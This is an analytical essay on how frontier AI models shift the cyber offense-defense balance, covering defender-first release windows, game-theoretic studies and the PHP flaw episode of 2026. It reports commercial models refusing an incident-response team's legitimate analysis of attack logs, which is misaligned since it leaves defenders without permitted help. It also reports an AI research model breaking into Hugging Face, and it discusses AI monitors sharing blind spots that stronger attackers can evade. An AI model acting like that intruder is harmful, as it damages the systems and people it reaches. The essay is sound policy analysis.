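- It can give the model to the defender now and to everyone W weeks later. The attacker makes do with the previous generation in the meantime.
- It can withhold the model from both sides, who then both use the previous generation.

The developer cares about the defender's welfare but also loses something for every week it holds the model back.

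To set how fast users install patches, Landolt and colleagues used data from the security company Edgescan, which put the average time to fix a known flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. That is nine weekly rounds, so in the model one user in nine installs the patch each week. Nobody has measured the chance that a given AI model completes a given step in a week, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who read benchmark results and estimated the chances for five models. For Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimates were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, they were 7%, 4%, 9% and 12%.

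These chances imply average waiting times. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps, and allowing one week to ship the patch, gives the following race when both sides have the same model:

| Model that both sides use | Attacker's average weeks to a working exploit | Defender's average weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
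| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

The defender is more likely to succeed at each step but has more steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues say these extra steps let the attacker finish first. By their panel's averages, the attacker finishes first only from Opus 4.5 onward. The defender narrowly wins with the two older models, but the attacker then improves faster, especially at building exploits.

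In the model, installation depends on users and not on AI, so it takes nine weeks with both GPT-4o and Mythos Preview. That is about a fifth of the 44 weeks from the start of the search to full protection with GPT-4o, and nearly half of the 19 weeks with Mythos Preview.

As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Defender welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the harm from a week's attack on users who have installed no patches. This is probably because the more frequent attacks hit users who are better patched. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

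A head start lets the defender finish first. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender ships a patch after about 10 weeks and the attacker has an exploit after about 12. With two flaws to fix, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview is a 24-week window. Attack frequency then falls from 0.34 to 0.27, its level when both sides had GPT-4o, and the defender avoids about a quarter of the harm.

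In this model, the defender's protection comes from the difference in capability between the two sides, and the level they share matters little. That is a problem in any field where AI performance is close to its ceiling, because nobody can stay far ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes this point and adds that even a large lead may not help where attack is inherently easier. For example, a very good protein-prediction model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

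### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues describe their result as a strategy, not a precise duration, and their calculation supports that. The best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks with one flaw and twice that with two. They had to stop at three flaws to keep the game solvable, while Mozilla had 271 to deal with in Firefox alone. A real software maker has more than one engineer, so the window can't simply be scaled up, but a result this sensitive to the number of flaws is a weak guide to how long the window should be in practice.

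The cost of delay is also a guess, because developers don't publish it. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and found that higher costs shorten the window. The five experts behind the capability estimates were all the same AI model under different instructions, so they could share a mistake, and their disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty.

Some simplifications have the opposite effect. The model's attacker wants only to do damage and ignores cost, which exaggerates the harm. Its defender can watch the attacker's progress, which no real defender can do.

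In the model, the attacker also cannot get the new capability before the window closes. A window of 168 days from 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at the end of August, the last three weeks of the window would have given no protection against an attacker using GLM-5.3.

Landolt and colleagues varied each capability in turn and found that the speeds of writing and testing patches affected attack success and defender welfare most. Installation speed matters too. If all users could install a patch within about two weeks instead of nine, the attacker would gain nothing by working backward from it. These may be the most useful results, because a software maker can work on all three speeds without anyone restricting a model.

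### One head start after another

The game covers a single release, and Landolt and colleagues leave repeated releases to future work. But they did solve it separately for four successive releases, with one flaw each time and 150 random draws from the panel's range of estimates. Comparing the median window for each release with the time until the next model in the same series gives a rough test of whether the limits would overlap.

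| Model released | Median best window | Time until the next model | Does the window outlast it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 25 weeks (175 days) | About 32 weeks, to Opus 4.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 19 weeks (133 days) | About 10 weeks, to Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 weeks (77 days) | About 9 weeks, to Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 12 weeks (84 days) | At most 12 weeks, to Fable 5 | Yes, perhaps narrowly |

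Three of the four windows are longer than the interval. If developers had followed this advice, the limit on o4-mini would have ended in October 2025, and no model would have been under a limit for about the next seven weeks. From late November 2025 until the end of June 2026, at least one model would always have been under a limit. The limit on Opus 4.5 would have ended about a day before Mythos Preview appeared.

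The count of three is uncertain. The middle 80% of the draws gave windows of 2 to 15 weeks for Opus 4.6 and 9 to 25 weeks for Opus 4.5, so shorter windows with gaps between them are well within the model's uncertainty. The last row also depends on counting Fable 5, which was out by June, as a new generation rather than a safer version of the same one. Other choices would strengthen the result. The series skips GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, well inside the 25-week window for o4-mini. And with two flaws instead of one, the limit on Mythos Preview would have run into September, past any reasonable date for its successor.

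Laying single games end to end has a deeper problem, which is that each game starts with the attacker one generation behind. But in February and March 2026, the limits on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would both have been in force, so the defender would have had Opus 4.6 and the attacker only o4-mini, two generations back. Landolt and colleagues found that a bigger gap in capability makes the best window longer, which would increase the overlap. But a defender who had already spent ten weeks looking for flaws with Opus 4.5 would have fewer left to find, which would shorten the window. Their model can't show which effect is larger.

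A developer could avoid the overlap by releasing each model to the public on the day defenders get the next one, but this would still be a rolling limit that always keeps the public one generation behind.

The model gives some support to the treadmill argument's third premise, that each new advantage for attackers justifies a new limit. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws for each of the four releases. A developer who accepted the reasoning once would have accepted it every time, because equal access puts the defender back in the Red Queen's race.

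### Whom a limit delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) questions the assumption that attackers wait for a release. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may have other ways to get the capability, such as theft or a comparable foreign model, but small hospitals and volunteer programmers usually don't. A limit delays only those without a substitute, so it may hold back defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to delay.

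Commey assumes that each group obtains substitutes for a restricted model at a constant yearly rate. In his baseline, this takes sophisticated attackers about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After a year of restriction, 61% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model then gives new access to the remaining 39% and 50%, and to nearly all of the opportunistic attackers, who had no other route. Release can therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while increasing total misuse. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm the opportunistic attackers do.

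He also calculates the chance that a defender-first window produces a real head start. That requires the selected defenders to put protection in place before the attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ per year, attackers find substitutes at rate λ per year, and the window lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window closing.

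Commey's own example is discouraging. If defenders take two years on average, attackers take three months and the window lasts one year, the chance is about 0.11. Even an endless window would raise it only to about 0.111, so more time alone doesn't give defenders a head start.

The recent lag of open-weight models suggests a less lopsided case. If attackers need six months on average, defenders need a little under five (Commey's baseline for selected defenders), and the window lasts half a year, the chance that defenders finish first and within the window is about 0.50. Doubling the window to a year raises that chance only to 0.55, while halving the defenders' average time raises it to 0.69. On these numbers, a government with money to spend would do better to help defenders move faster than to keep the limit in place longer.

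The formula probably understates the value of a window, because its constant rate gives attackers some chance of success from the first day, and open-weight models don't arrive that way. If the attackers' substitute came exactly six months after the release, the same defenders and the same window would give a chance of 0.71. The constant rate is more realistic for an intelligence service that might steal the model at any time.

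Commey then compared four policies: lasting controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. He gave each a welfare score that combined the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the cost of a release that nobody can undo. With 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs, the policies came out best this often:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it scored best |
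|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then public release | 31.3% |
| Lasting controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey says these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he allowed. Lasting control won 7.7% of the time when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. In 118 of the 642 cases where the defender-first window came out ahead, it led by less than a hundredth of a point, compared with a typical margin of about a quarter of a point.

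In Commey's model, lasting control won 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse of an open model by casual criminals was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2% of the time when it was in the highest. The speed at which sophisticated attackers found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% at the slow end to 12.9% at the fast end. This is awkward for both sides of the treadmill debate, which argue mostly about how fast capabilities spread.

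Nominally equal access can also be unequal in use, as in a case Commey describes. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The company's response team tried to use commercial models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards misclassified records of an attack as an attempt to carry one out, and the team finished the job with its own copy of GLM-5.2. OpenAI later identified an internal research model, which it had been running with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible for the break-in. The attacker was therefore less restricted than the commercial models the defenders had tried to use. This is one incident with unnamed providers, and Commey doesn't claim that open release would have prevented it.

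### A race without a last round

Each model so far ends after one release or one decision. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a continuing contest. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they stress that the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. In the final chapter, the attacker's capability keeps growing, and the defender can spend money in two ways.

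Defenders can watch for attacks and respond to them, or they can remove a weakness altogether, for example by revoking a password or deleting a dangerous tool. Detection has to be updated repeatedly, because a stronger attacker can evade last year's monitors. A weakness only has to be removed once, because later attackers can't use it either.

Nagaraj and Lee compare the total cost of removing a weakness with that of keeping up detection, discounting future spending. In their illustration, with a discount rate of 10% a year, removing the weakness costs 2 units however fast the attacker improves. Keeping up detection costs 5 units if the attacker's capability doesn't grow, 8 if it grows by 3.75% a year and 50 if it grows by 9%. If growth reaches the discount rate, no finite budget is enough for detection.

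Measured growth is much faster than those rates. Claude's success rates doubled in four to six months, which implies a fourfold to eightfold increase each year. Success rates can't keep doubling, and they may be a poor measure of what Nagaraj and Lee mean by capability. But if anything close to that pace continued, their model would rule out any reliance on detection.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the price of detection stays fixed while the attacker improves. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that they don't model growth in the defender's capability. If better AI made detection cheaper as fast as it made attackers stronger, the cost in their example would stay at 5 units indefinitely. People who think defensive AI will keep pace expect exactly that, so the model isn't evidence against them.

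Nagaraj and Lee also consider weaknesses that the defender can reduce but not eliminate. The defender removes them at a steady pace while the attacker's growing capability opens new ones. The outcome depends on where the race starts. From some starting points, the defender gets ahead, the attacker has less and less to gain from investing, and the danger fades. From others, new weaknesses appear faster than the defender can remove them, and the danger grows without bound. This offers a reason to hope that a temporary limit on access could stay temporary, since a head start might move the race from a losing position to a winning one, after which the defender would no longer need it.

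The hopeful outcome requires the attacker's capability to shrink when there is less to attack. That may hold for a criminal group that builds its own tools, but it seems wrong for general-purpose AI, which companies improve for many reasons unrelated to hacking. If capability keeps rising even when there is less to attack, Nagaraj and Lee's equations imply that a defender working at a constant pace must eventually fall behind, unless new capability stops opening new weaknesses.

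They also warn that security teams running many AI monitors built on one model give them all the same blind spots. Different models would have different blind spots. If a third of the variation in each monitor's errors is shared, averaging a thousand monitors still leaves that third in place. Overlapping discoveries help when a defender finds the same flaws as the attacker, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argue, but defenders gain little from all finding the same flaws as one another.

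### The number that every model assumes

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an operation. Garfinkel and Dafoe count flaws that only the attacker knows. Landolt and colleagues measure harm to users, Commey adds the benefits of access, and Nagaraj and Lee mostly compare costs. A new model could increase the number of flaws known only to the attacker and still reduce harm to users. The 2025 paper suggests that asking what would help defenders is more useful than asking which side is ahead, and the theories agree more on that question. Faster testing, faster installation and the permanent removal of weaknesses help the defender in every theory that includes them.

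None of the theories can show whether the treadmill problem is real, because each takes the disputed quantity as given. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a program with a fixed number of flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* presents a game that begins with one, two or three flaws and never adds more. Commey considers one stated capability at a time and lists six unmeasured inputs, including how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection. Nagaraj and Lee include a rate at which stronger attackers open new weaknesses, but they chose its value for illustration.

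That rate matters more than anything else in their model. If it is zero, removing weaknesses becomes ever cheaper relative to detection as the attacker's growth approaches the discount rate, and the defender can in principle finish the job. If it is above zero, removal's cost advantage levels off and the defender never finishes. Estimating the rate would take evidence about actual flaws, particularly whether a new AI model finds many in software already searched with the previous one.

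## Does each new model find weaknesses that the last one missed?

Two opposing hypotheses predict very different rates at which more capable models will expose new weaknesses in software. The depletion hypothesis holds that old code contains a limited number of flaws, so as strong models find them and engineers fix them, each new model has fewer left to find. The replenishment hypothesis holds that the supply keeps growing, because each generation can exploit bugs that nobody could turn into an attack before, and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Limits on access to the newest cyber models can eventually end if depletion is right, but if replenishment is right, the case for them will return for as long as models improve.

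We can't tell the two apart just from a rise in the number of flaws found from one model to the next. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs that a skilled enough attacker could exploit. Each generation of models can find a larger share of them, and engineers fix everything one model finds before the next arrives.

| Generation | Share of the 1,000 bugs within reach | New flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 20 |
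| Second | 20% | 180 |
| Third | 50% | 300 |
| Fourth | 75% | 250 |
| Fifth | 90% | 150 |
| Sixth | 95% | 50 |

The second generation finds nine times as many flaws as the first, even though the number left to find keeps shrinking, so the first three rows alone could suggest that the problem will get worse without end. If programmers added 40 bugs in new code between generations, the early pattern would be the same, but the count would eventually settle at around 40 instead of falling toward zero.

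The more serious worry is that 1,000 may be far too low. Software contains many bugs that its maintainers regard as harmless because they see no practical way to exploit them. One such bug became famous in October 2026. If better models keep finding ways to exploit these bugs, the number of usable flaws could grow for a long time before it shrinks.

### The PHP flaws

PHP, the language behind the exploit in Hacktron's test, runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's maintenance, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

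In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), a limited budget confined the audit to the most critical parts. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a Japanese article based on the Foundation's own review, gives the fullest account of what followed. While fixing what the auditors had found, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed signs of a further problem. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, so clearer problems took priority. The possible repairs also looked risky because they meant changing the core of PHP, which could break existing programs, and some would have forced outside developers to change their extensions. The security team wanted the developers to agree on one repair, but they couldn't, and the work stalled.

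Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, notes that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004, but researchers could not reproduce a working one.

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP at the Foundation's request, using OpenAI's tools. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way for an outsider to run commands on a PHP server without a password. OpenAI's own researchers found the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. Between them the teams used frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The flaws dated back more than a decade and were in PHP's core, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code was faultless.

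The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. OpenAI said the delay was due to complex work that required major changes to the engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Before the release, the developers shared the fix with companies that distribute PHP, which agreed to say nothing about it until a set time.

The embargo was supposed to end on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) describes how it broke, following the Foundation's timeline. On the afternoon of 20 October, the reference numbers of the two flaws began spreading on forums and social media, along with an incorrect release time and severity score. No technical details had leaked yet. That evening the PHP project announced that it would release the fix a day early. About half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video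 of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.

The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, published software containing it more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix before most users could install it. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that he had consulted other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not only his customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a consultant whose post was among the first leaks apologized and said a contact had told them there was no embargo.

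Amazon runs decoy servers, called honeypots, to attract and study attackers. One of them recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the announcement, which suggests that the flaws were already known. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it doesn't know how the attacker got the information. Someone inside the embargo may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently. Independent discovery would be much worse, because it would mean that attackers could already find such flaws themselves, an ability the embargo was meant to keep ahead of.

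### What damage followed

The most visible damage came from precautions. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly while staff installed the update. Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia also went offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Attempted attacks rose from thousands before the announcement to millions afterward.

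Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. On 24 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity saw attackers run commands on three of his decoy servers. As Clubic's *PHP2Shell* points out, he had set the servers up to make attacks easier, so the case shows that the method works but provides little evidence about ordinary servers.

The security company Dream then reported a real campaign against firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP. According to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*, the attackers scanned 19,000 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, picked out 240 vulnerable ones and broke into only 24 of them. They also broke into a management server belonging to an organization affiliated with the US government. To gain full control, they needed a flaw in Linux as well. Hacktron notes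 that Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, checked the attackers' tools and the results. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' computers but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

Check Point, another firewall maker, traced attacks on its own products back to 30 October. Some of those attacks left behind destructive tools. Unit 42 reported that attackers had breached a European government through PHP, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they got in, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

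About three weeks after the fix, the security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that he had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation, but that nobody can see the whole internet and earlier break-ins may still come to light. The confirmed harm was small compared with the number of vulnerable servers, but its full extent remains unknown.

### Success or warning?

The columnist Dave Lee, in *PHP vulnerabilities*, calls the episode the most significant victory so far for defenders in the age of AI hacking. He compares it to the Year 2000 problem, when engineers did enough work in advance that little happened and the public wondered what the fuss had been about. Defenders found the flaw first, prepared a fix, warned the large internet companies and told everyone else once they could install it.

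OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* makes a general version of this argument, saying that defenders have two lasting advantages. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models before attackers have open-weight equivalents. The PHP case fits this fairly well. Calif had a working exploit in August, and the open-weight models that Hacktron tested in October still could not adapt one to a new target.

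But the head start was only part of the reason for the small amount of harm, because the flaws were also hard to exploit. Even with ten weeks of preparation, the outcome might have been very different if the leaked video had pointed to an easy attack. The danger also isn't over, because attackers with better tools could return to servers that still lack the fix. On 19 November, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still running without it, according to data from the search company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). The real share is probably lower, because Censys relies on the version numbers that servers report, and some suppliers add fixes without changing the number.

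Servers with the fix are safe from this flaw forever, which supports the depletion hypothesis. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, expects AI to exhaust the flaws in old software and make way for safer programs. He also expects developers to use the same tools on code before they release it. Jake Williams, of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, that he expects more old bugs to surface but thinks "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

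Some of the most alarmed people in the industry expect the danger to pass. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, warned of a "tsunami" of flaws and asked security teams to hold on for about 18 months. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, expects two extraordinary years. Those forecasts make sense only if the supply of flaws is finite, or if defenders eventually find flaws faster than programmers create them. But Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks that people will be able to fix all the bugs, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026).

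Sundararajan distrusts the incentives behind such warnings. She compares the AI companies to a private fire service that profits from fires, because they sell tools that can be used for both attack and defense. Her suspicion is reasonable, since all three executives run or work for companies that sell protection, but the executives may still be right.

The replenishment hypothesis draws on the same story. People had known about the underlying bug for two years and had left it alone because no attacker could use it, or "at least, not a human one", as the Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that the flaws would have stayed harmless without AI. In IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*, Joseph Perry of the consultancy Arcova similarly says that if only time and complexity stood between a bug and an attack, an attacker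 can now pay for computing instead. On this reading, each generation makes some harmless bugs dangerous, and earlier searches could not have removed them because searchers had no reason to count them as flaws.

This is the better argument for a treadmill, but the PHP case gives it only limited support. Nobody seems to have reported trying the same search with an older model, so it's unclear how much depended on the newest generation. Card says that a person decided where to look, and Calif's researchers also supplied expertise. Wiz estimates that one of its researchers did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months, which suggests that the models saved labor but not that people could never have done the work. Wiz is owned by the company whose model it used, so the estimate also promotes its owner's product.

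The maintainers could also have removed the bug in 2024, and then no later model could have used it. The Foundation has called the delay a structural failure of its decision process and its resources, and it is changing its rules so that a majority vote can settle a dispute over a repair. Maintainers who fix bugs whether or not anyone can exploit them also reduce the number of "harmless" bugs, but there are more of these than exploitable ones, and the same few people have to fix both.

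### Later searches of the same software

The best comparison would follow one program through several generations of models, and Firefox comes closest to that. Mozilla found 271 flaws in it with Mythos Preview, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, the previous generation. But the imaginary program above had a jump of about the same size while its stock of flaws was running down. The count also depends on how much code the engineers searched and how much computing they paid for, so part of the increase may reflect a bigger search.

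In June, after the 271 fixes, OpenAI listed exploitable flaws that it had reported in several browsers, including ten in Apple's Safari, five in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages and one in Firefox, according to The Hacker News (2026). The low number for Firefox is weak evidence that Mozilla's spring fixes made it safer, because OpenAI did not present the list as an equal search of each browser and one flaw is too few to conclude much from. In the autumn, Epoch AI's attacks on the latest versions of Firefox used another flaw that nobody had published. So the spring search either missed some flaws or came too early to catch those introduced by later code.

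Neither Mozilla nor Anthropic seems to have published a comparable count for Mythos 5, the next model in the series. So the Firefox record has two data points and some scattered reports, which isn't yet enough to show whether the yield is rising or falling.

PHP's security flaws form a second, messier series. The security team published 15 numbered flaws between July and the October emergency. On 19 November it fixed 18 more in one release, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The release also fixed more than 100 other bugs. The security firm Depthfirst found one of the critical flaws with frontier models tuned for security work.

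The larger batch came after the most intensive search in PHP's history, which looks like replenishment, but there are at least three other possible explanations. First, October's publicity sent many more people to look at PHP, so effort rose along with the count. Second, publication lags behind discovery. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI said on 21 October it had already found other significant vulnerabilities and was working on fixes, so a flaw published in November, in PHP or elsewhere, may have been found in August. Third, some of the flaws seem to be new. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* describes two critical ones as affecting version 8.5, the newest supported branch, which suggests that recent changes introduced them.

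The severity of the flaws is weak evidence of depletion. Most of the critical ones can be exploited only in an unusual setup, as one would expect if searchers had already removed the easier cases. The flaw that Depthfirst found is an exception, because it affects how PHP stores visitors' sessions by default. With one exception among seven, the pattern could be read either way.

There is also some direct evidence that repairs reduce later work. In September, the PHP Foundation's *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026) described an influx of AI-assisted reports that the Foundation had to hire extra help to handle. Many were about bugs that didn't count as security flaws, but the Foundation thought these bugs were worth fixing anyway, partly because each fix prevents future reports about the same bug.

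### Black October and the monthly counts

The PHP flaws were among five serious incidents that became public between 16 and 23 October, and people on social media began calling the month "Black October". The other four on Hacktron's list are a flaw in Google's Brotli compression software, a chain of flaws in the home media server Plex, a flaw in the programming platform GitLab, and eight weak keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

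The label groups events that have little in common. Plex had released its fix in early August, more than two months before attackers used the flaws, so the attacks succeeded because of outdated software rather than a new discovery. Nobody has confirmed any misuse of the eMudhra keys, and browsers blocked them quickly. Some online lists also included break-ins at software suppliers, one of which had run from April to July. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) warns that the incidents differ in nature, scale and timing, and that a newly disclosed flaw does not mean an attack has taken place. A cluster of bad news in one week is therefore much weaker evidence about the treadmill than the long-run counts.

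Epoch AI compiled the number of significant vulnerabilities that some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects report each month. That number rose from a couple of dozen in a typical month a few years ago to about 600 by October 2026, according to Mother Jones, or roughly 25 times as many.

More reports do not mean that software has become 25 times more dangerous. A flaw goes unreported for nearly all of the time it exists, and a report usually leads to a fix. If defenders searched their code ten times as hard and attackers did nothing new, the monthly count would rise sharply while users became safer. The count also includes flaws that no attacker will ever exploit. Daniel says that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of known vulnerabilities, and he sees no sign that the share is rising. He adds that many reports from AI tools are wrong or concern software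 that is never connected to the internet. PHP's security team dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or could not be reproduced, alongside the 15 that led to published flaws.

However, if Daniel's five percent held steady while the total grew, attackers would use far more flaws. Five percent of 24 flaws a month is about one, while five percent of 600 is 30. For harm to stay level, the share would have to fall a long way. It might, because attackers also have limited time and don't need 30 new ways into a company that still hasn't fixed last year's flaws. The number of flaws attackers use each month is therefore a better measure of harm than the growth in reports.

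Nathan Lambert expects reported flaws to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and flattening only after a long time, once most of the flaws the tools can find are gone. The steep part of an S-curve looks the same as growth without limit, so the monthly counts cannot yet show whether he is right.

### What people found before AI

Long before language models existed, security researchers argued about whether finding flaws depletes the supply. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2004) pointed out that fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found that same flaw. If a program has a vast number of flaws, two searchers will rarely find the same one. Publishing a flaw then does little to shrink the supply, but it tells attackers how to get into systems that nobody has updated. Rescorla examined how quickly people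 reported flaws in several operating systems as each version aged. He found no clear decline, so any depletion was too slow for him to detect.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) found a decline when they studied a better-documented case. In *Milk or Wine*, they traced reported flaws across 15 versions and seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They worked out which version had introduced each flaw, so they could separate old code from new, which a simple count of reports can't do.

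About 61% of the lines in the final version of OpenBSD had not changed since the start of the study, and 62% of the reported flaws were already present then. People reported flaws in that original code at a falling rate. The decline was statistically strong but slow, and half of the original flaws that came to light took at least 2.6 years to do so. The remaining 38% of the flaws came in with later code. The OpenBSD results therefore support both hypotheses, since old code got safer over several years while new code kept introducing flaws.

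If AI made searching ten times faster and changed nothing else, a lifetime of 2.6 years would shrink to about three months, close to the time between new models. That would favor depletion. But the PHP bug suggests that models also bring some known bugs within an attacker's reach. Another hint came in October, when Anthropic's researchers reported bugs in widely used software libraries that had survived trillions of automated test runs. They found the bugs with formal verification, which checks code by mathematical proof. A new method can evidently find a good deal in code that an old method had searched almost exhaustively.

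For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied rare evidence, a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that were not publicly known when the collectors obtained them. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years before someone else made the flaw public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. Before 2017, two groups searching the same software seem to have found very few of the same flaws, which is the situation Rescorla feared.

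At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that an outsider would find and publish a particular flaw during PHP's ten-week embargo would have been about 1%. Instead, OpenAI's researchers traced the same cause on the same day as Calif, Wiz reported a related route within two weeks, and an unknown attacker tried to use the flaws before the announcement. The comparison is imperfect because Calif and OpenAI were partners in the same program, the attacker may have relied on a leak, and PHP was an obvious target once frontier models had improved. Even so, three finds in two weeks are hard to reconcile with RAND's rate.

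More overlap could favor defense, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested. But a defender who finds a flaw can no longer count on having years to repair it before someone else finds it.

### How to tell the hypotheses apart

A fair test would give each new generation of models the same version of a large program, with the same instructions and computing budget. Researchers would count only the flaws that no earlier model had found and that nobody had published, because a newer model may have read about published flaws in training. If the count fell over three or four generations, that would be good evidence of depletion. If it held steady or rose, the replenishment hypothesis would look right, at least for that program.

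Two controls would make the result easier to believe. The first is to rerun the oldest model with a much larger budget, since some of the apparent gain in skill may come from more searching. The second is to have each model also search a newly written program. If models find fewer flaws in old code, that could mean that few flaws remain or that models have stopped improving. Finding many flaws in the new program would rule out the second explanation.

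The PHP case suggests a different experiment. Most large projects keep lists of known bugs that their maintainers consider impractical to exploit. A project could give the same list to successive models and record how many of the bugs each one turns into a working attack. If the number were small and fell over time, the PHP case would look like an accident of poor follow-up. If it kept growing, that would mean that newer models make more flaws dangerous, and that an audit can only show a program is safe from the attackers that exist at the time.

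Projects that already receive AI-assisted reports could estimate how many flaws remain, without new experiments, by comparing separate searches. If two teams find 60 and 50 flaws in the same program and 30 appear in both sets, each team has probably found a good share of the total, and the best estimate of the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. If only 3 appear in both, the estimate is 1,000. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula in reverse. Similar models would find too many of the same flaws, making the estimate too low. Teams using models from different developers would give a better estimate, and PHP's maintainers have already received reports from at least two such teams. For now, the Foundation counts duplicates together with invalid and irreproducible reports, so the overlap is not public.

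## Can defenders repair systems as fast as new models expose them?

Even if the supply of flaws never ran out, limits on access could end as long as defenders repaired each batch before the next model arrived. Some people think this will happen because a model that finds a flaw can also write the repair. They expect the repair time D to fall with every generation, which would make today's D a poor guide to whether future limits will overlap.

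### Saxe's case for the defenders

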